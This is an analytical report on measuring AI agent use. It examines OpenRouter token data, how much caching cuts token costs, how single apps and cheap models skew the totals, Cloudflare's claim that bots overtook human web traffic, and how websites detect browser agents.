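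Something like this seems to have happened on OpenRouter. The late-2025 figures implied that reasoning tokens were roughly 3% of all tokens. By September 2026, output and reasoning tokens combined made up only about 2.4% of the total for agentic and human keys together, so the reasoning share must have been lower. Anyone relying on the reasoning share would have concluded that agent use was shrinking while agents' tokens multiplied many times over.

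The absolute number of reasoning tokens probably rose because the platform grew so fast. It rises when agents do more work, when people ask harder questions, and when developers set models to think for longer before answering. OpenRouter's newsletter combines reasoning with ordinary output, so it can't show whether agents' 1% is mostly planning or mostly commands.

### What a million agent tokens cost

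Cached tokens also make agents' share of tokens differ from their share of spending. OpenRouter calculates the effect for one million agentic tokens at the October 2026 prices of Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model.

| Kind of token | Number | Price per million | Cost with caching | Cost without caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached prompt | 870,000 | $0.20 | $0.17 | $1.74 |
| Fresh prompt | 120,000 | $2.00 | $0.24 | $0.24 |
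| Output, including reasoning | 10,000 | $10.00 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | $0.51 | $2.08 |

Without caching, the 870,000 repeated tokens would be billed at the full $2 rate, and the total bill would be four times as high. With caching, those tokens are 87% of the total but about a third of the bill. Output is 1% of the tokens and almost a fifth of the bill.

The example leaves out the premium that some providers charge the first time they store a piece of text. A 25% premium on all the fresh tokens would add 6 cents. Newer models discount cached tokens more heavily. A cached token costs a twentieth of the input price on Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with a tenth on Sonnet 5.

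At the same prices, a million tokens from human keys would cost roughly $2.28 to $2.96, depending on how many of the prompt tokens are cached. Seven million agent tokens would cost about $3.60. Human tokens cost more on average because a much larger share of them are output, which is more expensive. Agents use seven times as many tokens as people, but would account for only 55% to 61% of the two groups' spending if everyone used Sonnet 5.

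*Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans* estimated a larger gap for August, with agents' bill about twice people's and their token use 5.2 times as high. The estimate depends heavily on the cached share, and the commentary gave two figures for it, roughly 70% from Walker and over 85% from Andreessen Horowitz. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, agents' bill is 1.9 times people's with a 70% cached share, but only 1.2 times with 85%. The method also prices output the same as input, which understates the cost of people's tokens. At Sonnet 5's prices and the September proportions, the two bills would be about equal if agents used 5.2 times as many tokens as people.

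Mboizi (2026), in *AI Agents Use 5 Times More LLM Tokens Than Humans*, makes the general point that token volume doesn't translate directly into cost. The choice of model can widen the difference greatly. Gülen quotes Clark as saying that Chinese open-weight models are "disproportionately heavy in agentic flows run by U.S. firms". In February, one of them, MiniMax M2.5, cost $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens, against $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.6. If all agents used MiniMax M2.5 and all people used Claude Opus 4.6, with cached tokens at a tenth of the input price, agents would account for 88% of the tokens but less than a tenth of the spending. Real customers aren't divided nearly so neatly, but cheap models and cached tokens help explain why paid token use on OpenRouter grew 44-fold between early January and mid-November 2026 while spending grew only 7.6-fold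 (EconoTimes, *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell*, 2026).

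## How one application or model can move a platform's totals

OpenRouter's token counts cover only its own customers, who account for a small and unusual part of the world's AI use. One popular application or cheap model can therefore change the totals a lot in a few weeks, even if AI use elsewhere stays the same.

### Whom OpenRouter represents

Clark estimates that OpenRouter handles roughly 1% of the world's AI model traffic. Half of the platform's volume comes from the United States, according to SaaStr. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) gives a much higher estimate, 5 to 10% of global token volume, but Clark's is easier to believe because Activant Capital's is hard to reconcile with another figure in the same analysis. Fireworks, a company that hosts models, reports 25 trillion tokens a day, which Activant Capital puts at about nine times OpenRouter's volume. If OpenRouter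 had 5% of the world's tokens, Fireworks would have 45%. If OpenRouter had 10%, the two would account for all of them, leaving none for OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

Most AI use never reaches OpenRouter. People with a Claude or ChatGPT subscription bypass it, and large firms often do too, by signing contracts with the developers or buying through a cloud provider such as Amazon. Others run downloadable models on their own machines, and the AI laboratories run agents in-house. The amount of use outside OpenRouter can be large. Activant Capital reports that Meta's employees used 73.7 trillion tokens within 30 days, while its figures imply that OpenRouter handled about 83 trillion over the same length of time.

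Coding tools can also have large gateways of their own. The OpenCode team said the tool had handled 8 trillion tokens of one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 1 August 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *超7万亿！DeepSeek V4 Flash单周调用量登顶全球第一*. Free trials made up 5 trillion of those tokens. OpenRouter handled 7.22 trillion tokens of the same model in the whole week, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 Flash tops OpenRouter weekly ranking with 7.22 trillion tokens* (2026).

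Marks (2026), in *OpenRouter*, describes the platform's users as mostly individual developers and young companies. The platform's 5.5% fee gives its heaviest users a reason to leave and connect directly to the model companies. A startup whose agents succeed may therefore disappear from the data just as its agent use starts to grow quickly.

*Chart of the Day* (Kedrosky, 2026) describes these customers as eager to use the most advanced models, whereas YipitData, a market research firm, considers them price-sensitive and finds that they move to cheaper models faster than other groups of customers. The token counts fit YipitData's view better. *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* (Selland, 2026) found that, in about six weeks of data from August and September, roughly 80% of OpenRouter's volume went to models with an input price below $1 per million tokens, and 3.3% went to models at $5 or more.

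OpenRouter's coverage also changes over time. Its October 2026 total was nearly 25 times January's, according to EconoTimes. The world's AI use almost certainly didn't grow that fast, so some of the growth must have come from people moving existing AI work to OpenRouter. Stripe's purchase of the company could bring in more existing AI users. Marks suggests that Stripe's contacts in corporate finance departments could help OpenRouter win large companies, which it has barely pursued (it had two account executives in April). If those companies bring agents they already run, OpenRouter's agent count will rise even though nobody has delegated any new work to agents.

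### The OpenClaw surge

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that connects to a person's messaging apps and can run commands, browse the web, manage files and send email. Its developers saved the first version of the code on 25 November 2025. According to Willison (2026), it had 196,000 stars on GitHub by mid-February 2026. Users give stars to projects they like or want to follow.

OpenRouter's weekly volume doubled during this craze, from 6.4 trillion tokens in early January to 13 trillion by 9 February. On the best available figure, OpenClaw accounted for only about a quarter of the increase. A post by GPTProto Official on a developers' forum relays a chart from Andreessen Horowitz in which OpenClaw went from nothing to 13% of OpenRouter's tokens in six weeks, and 13% of 13 trillion is 1.7 trillion. The 13% figure is shaky because the post confuses OpenClaw with Claude Code in places.

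Even a quarter of the increase matters for the date when agents overtook people, which OpenRouter puts at 6 February, in the middle of OpenClaw's rise. The two groups were level then, so a few per cent of all tokens from one new agent would have been enough to bring that date forward by days or weeks.

OpenClaw's share probably went higher in March, when OpenRouter's *App & Agent Rankings* listed it at 4.97 trillion tokens in a week. That number equals 38% of the platform's weekly volume in early February and 18% of its weekly volume in June, so the March share was probably between the two. At its peak, OpenClaw used 822 billion tokens a day, nearly three times as many as the next application, according to Claw Times.

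OpenClaw's usage then fell to 240 billion tokens a day by early May (opcldatabase's *May 2026 snapshot* (2026)) and to 155 billion a day around September, when OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* page showed 4.65 trillion for 30 days. OpenRouter had grown so much in the meantime that this was only 1 or 2% of its tokens.

People may have kept using OpenClaw despite the fall, because they can connect it directly to a model company, and OpenRouter doesn't record that use. Amplifying's *OpenClaw Foundation* reports that OpenClaw leaves no mark in public code that outsiders can attribute to it, so public code can't show whether people stopped using it either.

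A single agent can matter so much partly because its requests are large. Codesota's *OpenClaw* (2026) lists 139.8 billion tokens and 2.4 million requests in late August, or about 58,000 tokens per request. The average request on OpenRouter in late 2025 had roughly a tenth as many. Codesota labels its figures as 30-day totals, but 139.8 billion is close to what OpenRouter's own page implies for a single day, so the label is probably wrong.

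Another weakness of the application rankings is that they cover only public applications that opt in to usage tracking, so an application can enter the list without any change in use. When opcldatabase recorded OpenClaw at the top in early May, it marked the agent as a new entry and suggested that OpenRouter might not have tracked it before, but OpenRouter had already listed it at the top in March. The same snapshot gives OpenClaw an 18.8% share, which implies that the total used to calculate it was 1.3 trillion tokens a day. OpenRouter was processing about 4 trillion a day by June, so the 18.8% was probably a share of tracked applications rather than of the whole platform.

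### Cheap Chinese models

*OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, by Asplund, reports that Chinese models went from about 2% of OpenRouter's usage in mid-2025 to more than half in 2026. OpenClaw contributed to this shift. Marks reports that OpenClaw's most-used model in April was Step 3.5 Flash, from the Chinese company StepFun.

Chinese models' share of OpenRouter's tokens depends heavily on the denominator. In the week to 2 August, the Chinese models in the platform's ranking handled 28.13 trillion tokens and the American ones 4.38 trillion, according to 华尔街见闻. Chinese models therefore had 87% of the two countries' combined tokens in the ranking. They had at least about 50% of the 56.8 trillion tokens handled by the whole platform, though the nationality of the models behind most of the remainder is unclear. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek独占平台四分之一，三位匿名模型“转正”后走向分化* gives Chinese models a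 75% share for the week to 1 November, but it counts only the top 20 models. The same tokens were 60% of the platform's total.

By autumn, most of the growth came from one model, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash released in October and known by its date, 1017. The table combines figures from 华尔街见闻, TechNode and DoNews with Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and 金融界's *DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017周调用量100万亿Token，连续六周居首* (2026).

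| Week ending | Platform total | Leading model | Its tokens | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August | 56.8 trillion | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7.22 trillion | 13% |
| 25 October | 188 trillion | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 33.6 trillion | 18% |
| 1 November | 194 trillion | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 48.1 trillion | 25% |
| 29 November | 252 trillion | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 100 trillion | 40% |

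Some of this growth was existing use moving from the old version to the new one. The new model kept the old one's API address, so developers' requests could switch to it without code changes. In the week to 1 November, use of the 1017 version grew by 43%, but DoNews calculates that use of all V4.1 Flash versions together grew by 22%.

In the week to 7 December the model still led OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* with 77.8 trillion tokens, six times as many as the next model, but its total had fallen 28% in a week. The drop of about 30 trillion tokens was more than the entire platform handled in a week in June. Tencent's Hy4 flash fell by 65% in the same week. The ranking does not include reasons for these falls, but the end of a free offer can have this effect. MiniMax M3.1 Flash lost 55% of its tokens when its free period ended in October.

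Concentration on this scale also affects the agent share. If agents had 76% of tokens in late November, as in October, and all of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017's tokens came from agents, then agents had only 60% of the tokens on all other models. One company's pricing could account for that difference of 16 percentage points.

Single models had shifted OpenRouter's totals before. In 2025, one xAI release accounted for about 60% of the platform's coding tokens and almost all of a new record in volume, according to a16z's *Jevons or Bust*.

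### Tokens and money

Paid tokens rose 44-fold up to mid-November 2026 while spending rose 7.6-fold, so the average price of a token fell by 83%. In the latest four-week comparison, tokens rose by 39% and spending was roughly flat. These figures exclude free models, resellers and customers who bring their own API keys, according to EconoTimes.

OpenRouter summarises the relationship as a price elasticity, which compares the growth in tokens with the fall in price. At an elasticity of 1, spending stays the same. The figure was 5.5 in the second quarter, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth up to 16 November, so lower prices raised spending a lot in spring but only slightly by autumn.

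EconoTimes reports that the average price, weighted by use, fell by 39% from October to November. But *OpenRouter in November 2026* (overfeed.news, 2026) found that 83% of OpenRouter's 374 paid models kept the same list price throughout November, and that the others had 129 cuts and 123 increases. Most of the fall therefore probably came from customers moving to cheaper models rather than from changes in list prices. However, the count gives little-used and dominant models equal weight, so a cut to one very popular model could also have contributed.

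Such a move can save a customer a lot of money. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 costs $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, with a 98% discount on cached tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)*. The million agent tokens that cost 51 cents on Claude Sonnet 5 would cost about 5 cents on the DeepSeek model. A customer who switched and kept the same budget could use nearly ten times as many tokens.

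Suppose an agent run costs 50 cents, and a company uses one to check each of its 100 most important code changes every month, saving $2 of an engineer's time per check. The company spends $50 and saves $200. If the price falls to 5 cents, checking 900 minor changes as well becomes worthwhile, saving 10 cents each. Token use rises tenfold and spending stays at $50, but the savings rise only from $200 to $290. The token count greatly exaggerates the growth in useful work because people add the least valuable tasks last, and spending doesn't reflect that growth at all.

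OpenAI discounted two of its GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, from 27 July to 14 August 2026, while a third, Sol, stayed at full price. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily token use rose 5.6-fold on Terra and 13.8-fold on Luna, but only 1.1-fold on Sol. Most of the share that Terra and Luna gained came from other companies' models, so customers were at least partly moving existing work. Average daily use was even higher after the discount ended, which OpenRouter says was "mostly thanks to a few whales". A handful of large customers can therefore keep a model's total high after most others have lost interest.

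Token use also grew faster than spending among businesses outside OpenRouter, but by a smaller margin. In *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, Tunguz (2026) reports that token use rose 11.1-fold among customers of Ramp, which manages company expenses, while their spending rose 4.7-fold. Tokens grew 2.4 times as much as spending at Ramp and 5.8 times as much on OpenRouter, although the periods may differ. The larger gap fits YipitData's view that OpenRouter's customers are unusually quick to switch to cheap models.

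Ranking by spending instead of tokens also changes the leaders. On 30 November, just after DeepSeek's model had taken 40% of a week's tokens, Google's models attracted the most spending on OpenRouter, passing Anthropic's for the first time in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026).

### Other gateways

Data from other gateways can check only some of these findings. Vercel, a web-hosting company, publishes a leaderboard of the models on its gateway by share of tokens. The leaderboard can show whether another group of developers chooses the same models, but a model's popularity is weak evidence of whether agents or people use it.

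Portkey, another gateway, handled over 500 billion tokens in 120 million requests a day in February 2026, for which its customers paid $500,000, according to Marks. That is about 4,200 tokens per request, fairly close to the average of 5,400 that Aubakirova and colleagues found on OpenRouter in late 2025. OpenCode's August figures, like OpenRouter's, show that DeepSeek V4 Flash was very popular, but they imply far greater use of it than OpenRouter's do. None of these figures separates use by agents from use by people.

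Some of the most useful data on token use will never be available to outsiders. Netflix, SAP and Stripe use LiteLLM, a gateway that companies can run on their own computers, so no intermediary can add up their tokens.

### Why the platform is still useful

OpenRouter's greatest strengths are that it updates its rankings daily and covers more than 500 models from over 80 providers, so it can show customers moving between companies. OpenAI's records could show that Luna's use had jumped during the discount, but not which competitors had lost the work. Daily changes need careful interpretation. In early December, eight of the top ten models gained between 18% and 78% in a single day, probably because a weekend had just ended.

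Changes also show up early on the platform. OpenClaw accounted for about 1.5% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 12 January, a month before the agent appeared briefly in a Super Bowl advertisement. If OpenRouter's customers adopt new tools and cheaper models sooner than others do, their behaviour may help predict what larger companies will do, even though it is a poor estimate of what they do now.

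The growth of agent use on OpenRouter didn't depend on OpenClaw, the application that helped to start it. Agentic keys caught up with human keys in token use in February, when OpenClaw was surging. By late September, when OpenClaw had shrunk to 1 or 2% of the platform, agentic keys used seven times as many tokens as human keys. To test whether the growth now depends on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, OpenRouter would need to publish the agent share without that model's tokens.

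## Cloudflare's 2026 report that bots request more pages than people

Cloudflare may record an agent's visit to a web page even if none of the agent's tokens passed through OpenRouter. The company carries traffic for millions of websites and publishes statistics about it through a service called Radar. On 3 June 2026 its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote on X that bots had overtaken people online for the first time, which he attributed to the growth of agentic traffic. He had expected this in 2027. Tom's Hardware reported that Radar showed bots making 57.5% of requests for web pages and people making 42.5%.

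Much of the coverage treated bots and AI agents as the same thing. Leong (2026) wrote in *AI Bots Are Now Dominating Internet Traffic Over Humans* that AI agents had "officially overtaken human beings as the primary users of the internet". Wheatley (2026) attributed the bots' entire share to "agentic bots" in *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans*. Cloudflare encouraged this reading. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear wrote in the company's July report, *Content Independence Day, one year on*, that agent traffic had crossed a historic threshold, but their evidence was that more than half of all traffic was non-human.

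Cloudflare's *Bot Traffic Worldwide* defines bot traffic as any non-human traffic. This includes search-engine crawlers, tools that check whether a site is working, price scrapers and attack software, most of which are much older than AI agents.

### How Cloudflare decides what is a bot

Radar covers only sites that use Cloudflare, which make up more than 20% of the web and 36% of the most visited sites, according to Weiss and colleagues. The sample is large, at over 81 million requests per second in 2025, but it isn't random. Some owners choose Cloudflare because they have trouble with bots, so bots' share of traffic could be higher in Radar's data than on the web as a whole.

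Cloudflare can't rely on the name a visitor gives, because most bots claim to be ordinary browsers. Bots claim to be Chrome in 78.6% of their requests, compared with 68.3% for people, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which draws on Radar's data. Cloudflare therefore also checks the visitor's behavior and technical features of the request, and scores each request from 1 to 99. A low score means the request is probably automated.

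Botcrawl's *Cloudflare Says Bots Are 57% of Web Traffic but They Are Wrong* describes this scoring and argues that the real share of bots must be higher, because well-disguised bots pass for people. Botcrawl sells its own traffic monitoring, but it is right that missing these bots lowers the measured share. However, Cloudflare presumably also mistakes some people for bots, and Botcrawl doesn't measure either error, so it hasn't shown that the real share is higher.

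Cloudflare's classification can also change. Bots' share of all requests rose by about two percentage points on 24 September 2026 and stayed there, with similar jumps the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker reasonably suspects that Cloudflare changed what it counts as automated. Small differences between readings taken months apart are therefore weak evidence that bot traffic changed.

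### Why the chart counts only HTML

Prince's figure covers only requests that return HTML, the format of web pages. Affiverse's *Cloudflare Bot Data Raises New Questions for Affiliate Attribution* (2026) quotes Radar's description of the chart as the distribution of bot and human requests "to HTML content".

The restriction makes sense because opening one page can take dozens of requests. If a person opens a recipe, the browser fetches the HTML and then perhaps 40 images, fonts and scripts. A crawler that collects only the text makes one request. Counting all 42 requests would attribute 98% of the traffic to the person, although the person and the crawler each visited one page.

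Whether bots or people make more requests depends on whether you count only requests for pages or requests for all kinds of content. In June 2026, bots made about 57% of page requests but only 34.8% of all requests, according to TechnologyChecker. Both figures can be right if people's browsers made about 2.5 times as many requests per page as bots did. *AI Bot Traffic by Country* (Elbeyoglu, 2026) used the same source and found that people still made 60.7% of all requests in October.

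Prince's figure covers only HTML, so it leaves out some requests from agents. An agent that needs a weather forecast may skip the website and get it from the forecaster's API, which usually replies in JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs. In February, Cloudflare (2026) added a breakdown of AI bots' requests by content type, which suggests that the omission is small for the bots that Cloudflare identifies by name. HTML made up 73.0% of their requests in October. JSON made up 5.4%, down from 7.1% in February.

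Plain text's share nearly doubled over the same months, from 4.4% to 8.4%. Elbeyoglu notes that this category includes files AI systems can read directly, such as llms.txt, a guide that some sites publish for them. But the breakdown covers only recognised AI bots. It probably leaves out agents that call APIs through general-purpose libraries, so it doesn't measure agents' total API use.

### How an AI bot gets its name and purpose

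Cloudflare recognises AI bots mainly by the names they declare. Its API documentation, for example, lists "GPTBot" as the pattern for OpenAI's training crawler. Anyone can send requests under that name, so the count may include fake requests. In October, requests under Google's crawler name, Googlebot, made up 91.7% of AI-bot requests to Turkish sites, and those sites refused 58.3% of all AI-bot requests. Worldwide, sites refused only 3.7% of Googlebot requests. Elbeyoglu suggests that either many of the Turkish requests were fake or a few large sites were blocking the real crawler.

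Cloudflare also keeps a stricter list of verified bots, whose identities it has checked by network address or cryptographic signature. The breakdown by purpose comes from the larger dataset of AI bots.

Cloudflare's *A deeper look at AI crawlers* (2025) introduced four categories of crawler purpose: training, search, user action and undeclared. User-action bots, such as ChatGPT-User, fetch pages in response to a person's prompt. A bot is "undeclared" if neither its operator nor other industry sources explain what it is for. Cloudflare later added a mixed category for crawlers such as Googlebot, which collects pages for both Google's search index and AI training.

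Cloudflare assigns one purpose to all visits from a bot, based on the bot's name. When Googlebot fetches a page, Cloudflare can't tell whether Google will use it for search results or to train a model, so it counts every Googlebot visit as mixed.

### What training and mixed-use crawlers leave over

In June 2026, 52% of crawler requests were for training and over 36% came from mixed-use crawlers, according to Weiss and colleagues. If the categories don't overlap, this leaves less than 12% for search, user action and undeclared bots together.

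The five categories don't overlap, and they add up to 100%. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) took the monthly figures directly from Radar. The table adds Elbeyoglu's figures for October.

| Purpose | Examples | Third quarter of 2025 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | GPTBot, ClaudeBot | 40.8% | 52.7% | 43.6% |
| Mixed | Googlebot, Bingbot | 55.6% | 39.0% | 39.3% |
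| Search | OAI-SearchBot, PerplexityBot | 1.3% | 5.0% | 11.6% |
| User action | ChatGPT-User, Claude-User | 1.8% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| Undeclared | Smaller bots | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.5% |

These are shares of requests from AI crawlers, including Googlebot and Bingbot, not of all bot traffic or all web traffic. PPC Land reported that bots made 57.4% of page requests in early June, and that training crawlers accounted for 50.6% "of the total" and search crawlers for 10.7%. These three figures can't be shares of the same total, because training and search crawlers would then have made 61.3% of requests, more than all bots combined.

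The breakdown implies that user-action bots made at most 2% of all page requests. They made 2.6% of AI crawlers' requests in June. About 73% of AI crawlers' requests were for HTML, so even if user-action bots fetched only HTML, they made at most 3.5% of AI crawlers' page requests. Bots made 57.5% of all page requests, so even if all those bots were AI crawlers, user-action bots would have made 3.5% of that 57.5%, or 2% of the total.

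The real figure was surely much lower, because most bots aren't AI crawlers. AI bots and Googlebot made only about 15% of bots' page requests in 2025. If that proportion still held in June 2026, user-action bots would have made about 0.3% of all page requests that month.

Another Radar series appears to contradict this. On the list of verified bots, Claude-User made 11.3% of requests in the week to 22 June and Googlebot made 14.2%, a ratio of about four to five. Googlebot made roughly a quarter of AI-crawler requests at the time. At that ratio, Claude-User alone should have made about 20% of them, eight times the share given for all user-action bots.

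Cloudflare most likely put visits by ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training crawler, under the wrong name on the verified list. ClaudeBot made 19.8% of AI-crawler requests in June, according to Elbeyoglu, which is almost exactly the amount in question, and Cloudflare has since renamed the verified entry "Claude". If the verified list was right, requests made for users were far more common than the table suggests, but still a minority of AI-crawler requests.

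### Was June 2026 the first crossing?

Bots already requested more pages than people in 2025, according to Cloudflare's figures. PPC Land reported that people made 43.5% of that year's page requests, bots unrelated to AI 47.9%, Googlebot 4.5% and other AI bots 4.2%. The bots' combined share was 56.5%, one percentage point below the share that Prince announced as the first time bots had passed people.

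The 2025 averages cover 1 January to 2 December. *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson) also describes how the shares changed during the year, in enough detail to reconstruct the bots' total share on several dates.

| Period | People | Non-AI bots | Googlebot and AI bots | All bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 43% | 50% | 7% | 57% |
| First days of June 2025 | 29 to 35% | 54 to 60% | 5 to 17% | 65 to 71% |
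| 2025 average | 43.5% | 47.9% | 8.7% | 56.5% |
| 2 December 2025 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 53% |
| Early June 2026 | 42.5% | Not separated | Not separated | 57.5% |

The row for June 2025 is an estimate because Belson gives only the 25-point gap between non-AI bots and people. The ranges allow for the lowest and highest shares that Googlebot and AI bots had during the year. Even at the bottom of the range, bots led people by more than they did when Prince made his announcement a year later.

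The figures for 2025 and 2026 are comparable enough to test the claim. Both count HTML requests to Cloudflare's customers, and both depend on how Cloudflare separates bots from people. But the 2025 figures are averages over 11 months, while the 2026 figures cover about a week, and Cloudflare may have changed its classification in between. We therefore can't tell whether bots' share was higher in June 2026 than in 2025. Only a very large change in classification, though, would turn the 2025 figures into a human majority.

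People may have briefly made more page requests than bots at some point between the two. Belson found that from 11 September 2025, people sometimes made more page requests than non-AI bots did. With Googlebot and AI bots included, bots were still ahead on 2 December, but people could have made most of the requests on other days that autumn or winter. If so, bots regained the lead in 2026 rather than taking it for the first time.

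A change to Radar's chart may explain the mistake. In December 2025, Belson warned readers that his page figures would differ from Radar's, which covered all types of content. By June, the chart that Prince cited covered only HTML. Bots made about 30% of all requests in the third quarter of 2025, so anyone who remembered that figure and then saw 57% would naturally have concluded that bots had just overtaken people. Prince's earlier forecast that bots would overtake people in 2027 also fits the measure of all requests better, since bots still made a minority of those.

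Prince was less definite about the timing than the headlines. He called the data "a bit messy" in a second post, and TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* reports him as saying that the crossover had happened over the last few months. Bots' share had reached 62% at one point in the preceding week. The French security firm Thales instead puts the crossover in 2023, according to Fortune (2026), and Wheatley notes that ordinary bots overtook people more than a decade ago.

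Bots' share of all requests did rise in 2026, from 29.6% in January to 34.8% in June, measured the same way throughout. It is less clear whether agents caused the rise, as Prince said. Bots' share of page requests rose by 4.5 points between 2 December and early June. User-action bots made at most 2% of page requests in June, and probably far less, so they can't explain most of that increase. Agents that don't identify themselves could have contributed more. A coding agent that appears as "axios", as Claude Code did in Borysenko's test, would probably count as a non-AI bot.

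### The 15-fold rise in requests made for users

User-action requests, the part of Cloudflare's data closest to agent use, grew very quickly in 2025. Belson reports an increase of over 15 times in the headline, but over 21 times between January and early December in the text. The review doesn't explain the difference.

Either way, the growth started from a very small base. User action began the year as the smallest of the three declared purposes, and training, at its peak, produced 32 times as many requests. Around the turn of the year, user-action bots made about 2.2% of AI-crawler requests, and AI crawlers made about 9% of page requests, so user-action bots made about 0.2% of page requests, or one in 500. A 15-fold rise to that level would have started from about one in 7,500.

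The best reason to use this series is that it follows people's habits. Cloudflare found a clear daily cycle in user-action requests in July 2025. ChatGPT-User made nearly three-quarters of these requests, and its traffic also followed a weekly pattern and dipped between June and August, when many students and workers were on holiday. Training requests had no clear cycle. A user-action request normally needs someone to ask for something, but an AI company can double its training crawls overnight to prepare a new model, even if its customers do nothing differently.

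The user action category has also been more stable than the others. TechnologyChecker first recorded training's share for the four weeks to 22 June as 52.3%. Cloudflare then moved bots between categories, so the figure for those same weeks was 45.9% when TechnologyChecker checked again in August and 51.2% when it checked in October. User action stayed at 2.6% in all three checks.

But a user-action request doesn't show that an agent was at work. If 40 people each ask ChatGPT when a museum closes, and each question causes one fetch, Radar counts 40 user-action requests, though this is ordinary chat with a live source. Radar also counts 40 if one agent spends half an hour on a task with many steps, fetching one page for each of 40 hotels and comparing them before recommending one.

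The number of pages fetched per question can change too. If OpenAI makes ChatGPT check three pages instead of one, user-action requests triple without anyone asking more questions or delegating any work. The 15-fold rise could therefore combine more users, more questions that need current information, and more pages per answer, which Cloudflare's data doesn't separate.

Blocking may inflate the count further, because Radar counts a request whether or not the site serves the page. If three sites refuse an agent and a fourth lets it in, the agent makes four requests to read one page. In October, websites served 24.4% of user-action requests, down from 47.2% in July, and refused 34.9% outright, according to Elbeyoglu, whose figures leave out six countries with suspicious data.

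Other changes hide agent use. An AI service can answer a user's question from pages that its search crawler collected earlier, so the question causes no new visit. Search crawlers' share of AI-crawler requests rose from 3.4% in February to 11.6% in October. Part of the increase came from ShapBot, which collects pages for the web APIs of a company called Parallel. ShapBot was absent in February and made 4.3% of requests by October. When agents use an index like this, Radar records only the crawler's earlier visit, under search, however many agents use the page afterwards.

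The series is also sensitive to a few websites. User action fell from 4.8% of AI-crawler requests in August to 3.1% in September. The swings are much larger in individual countries. ChatGPT-User made 55.2% of AI-bot requests to Brazilian sites in February, but Googlebot made the most by July. Elbeyoglu attributes such changes to single large platforms, which can shift a country's figures because Radar assigns each request to the country of the customer whose site received it.

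Even a stable series would cover only software that identifies itself. An agent that uses an ordinary browser, with no AI name in its requests, can't appear under user action, and if it behaves enough like a person, Cloudflare counts its requests among the 42.5% it attributes to people.

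## Counting AI agents that use a web browser

A browser agent operates a real web browser for a user. If someone asks it to reorder dog food, it opens the shop's website, searches for the brand, puts a bag in the cart and may check out. Many of these agents never declare an AI name, so Cloudflare's user-action category leaves them out. Security and analytics companies look for them in other ways, and several of these companies published figures in 2026.

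The figures depend heavily on where the browser runs. Meta's personal agent, Muse, uses a browser on its own virtual machine in a data centre. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas are browsers with built-in agents, which people install on their own computers.

### How a site recognises a browser agent

The simplest way to spot an agent is by the name in its user-agent string. This works only for agents that identify themselves, and cside, which sells detection tools, warns that browser-based agents such as Atlas and OpenClaw are less likely to do so. Names can also be false. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) found that a significant portion of the requests claiming to come from ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity bots came from outside those companies' infrastructure. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), scrapers use the names of popular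 assistants because website owners don't want to block the real ones.

A site can catch some impostors by checking the network address. SiliconANGLE describes how Fingerprint, a company that identifies website visitors, compares their addresses with the known ranges for ChatGPT and Claude. This works only if the site knows which addresses an agent uses. A data centre address is weaker evidence of an AI agent, because price scrapers and monitoring tools run on the same kind of rented machines. An agent running on someone's laptop has the same address as that person's own browsing.

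Cryptographic signatures are much harder to fake. Under a system called Web Bot Auth, the agent signs each request with a private key that only its operator holds, so an impostor who copies the agent's name still can't produce its signature. The site's security software fetches the matching public key from a known web address and uses it to check the signature, as Fingerprint explains.

Cloudflare began listing "signed agents" in August 2025. Lee's *The age of agents* lists the first group as ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. The last two provide remote browsers that their customers direct, so a signature can show which platform ran the browser but not what the customer used it for. A bigger gap is that Muse, xAI's Grok Bot and a startup's agent called Instinct leave most or all of their requests unsigned.

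A page can also run a JavaScript test in the visitor's browser. Simple crawlers download the page without running its scripts, so a count based on scripts leaves them out. Fingerprint recognises Muse and Grok Bot from signals its script collects. It gives them the verdict "bad" because they haven't proved who they are, although it says this doesn't mean they are malicious. A site owner who counts only the verdicts would therefore group a Muse user's shopping with attacks.

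Vouched, which also sells detection, points out that many of these tests fail when an agent controls the user's everyday browser. The browser is an ordinary one on an ordinary computer, and its name and address look normal. If the agent doesn't sign its requests, the site can identify it only by its behaviour.

Cloudflare's Precursor examines behaviour throughout a visit, including how the cursor speeds up and corrects itself. Cloudflare reports 206 million evaluations across 73,438 zones, or roughly websites, within 24 hours (Lee and Elmore, *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*). It also found that control often passes from a person to an agent and back during a session, meaning one continuous visit to a site. For example, someone might choose a jacket and then ask an assistant to handle the checkout. A count that gives each session one label classifies that whole visit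 as either human or agentic.

Counts made from outside therefore probably work best for agents that run in data centres. If people switched from cloud agents to agents in their own browsers, measured agent use could fall even if they delegated just as much work.

### What the 2026 figures count

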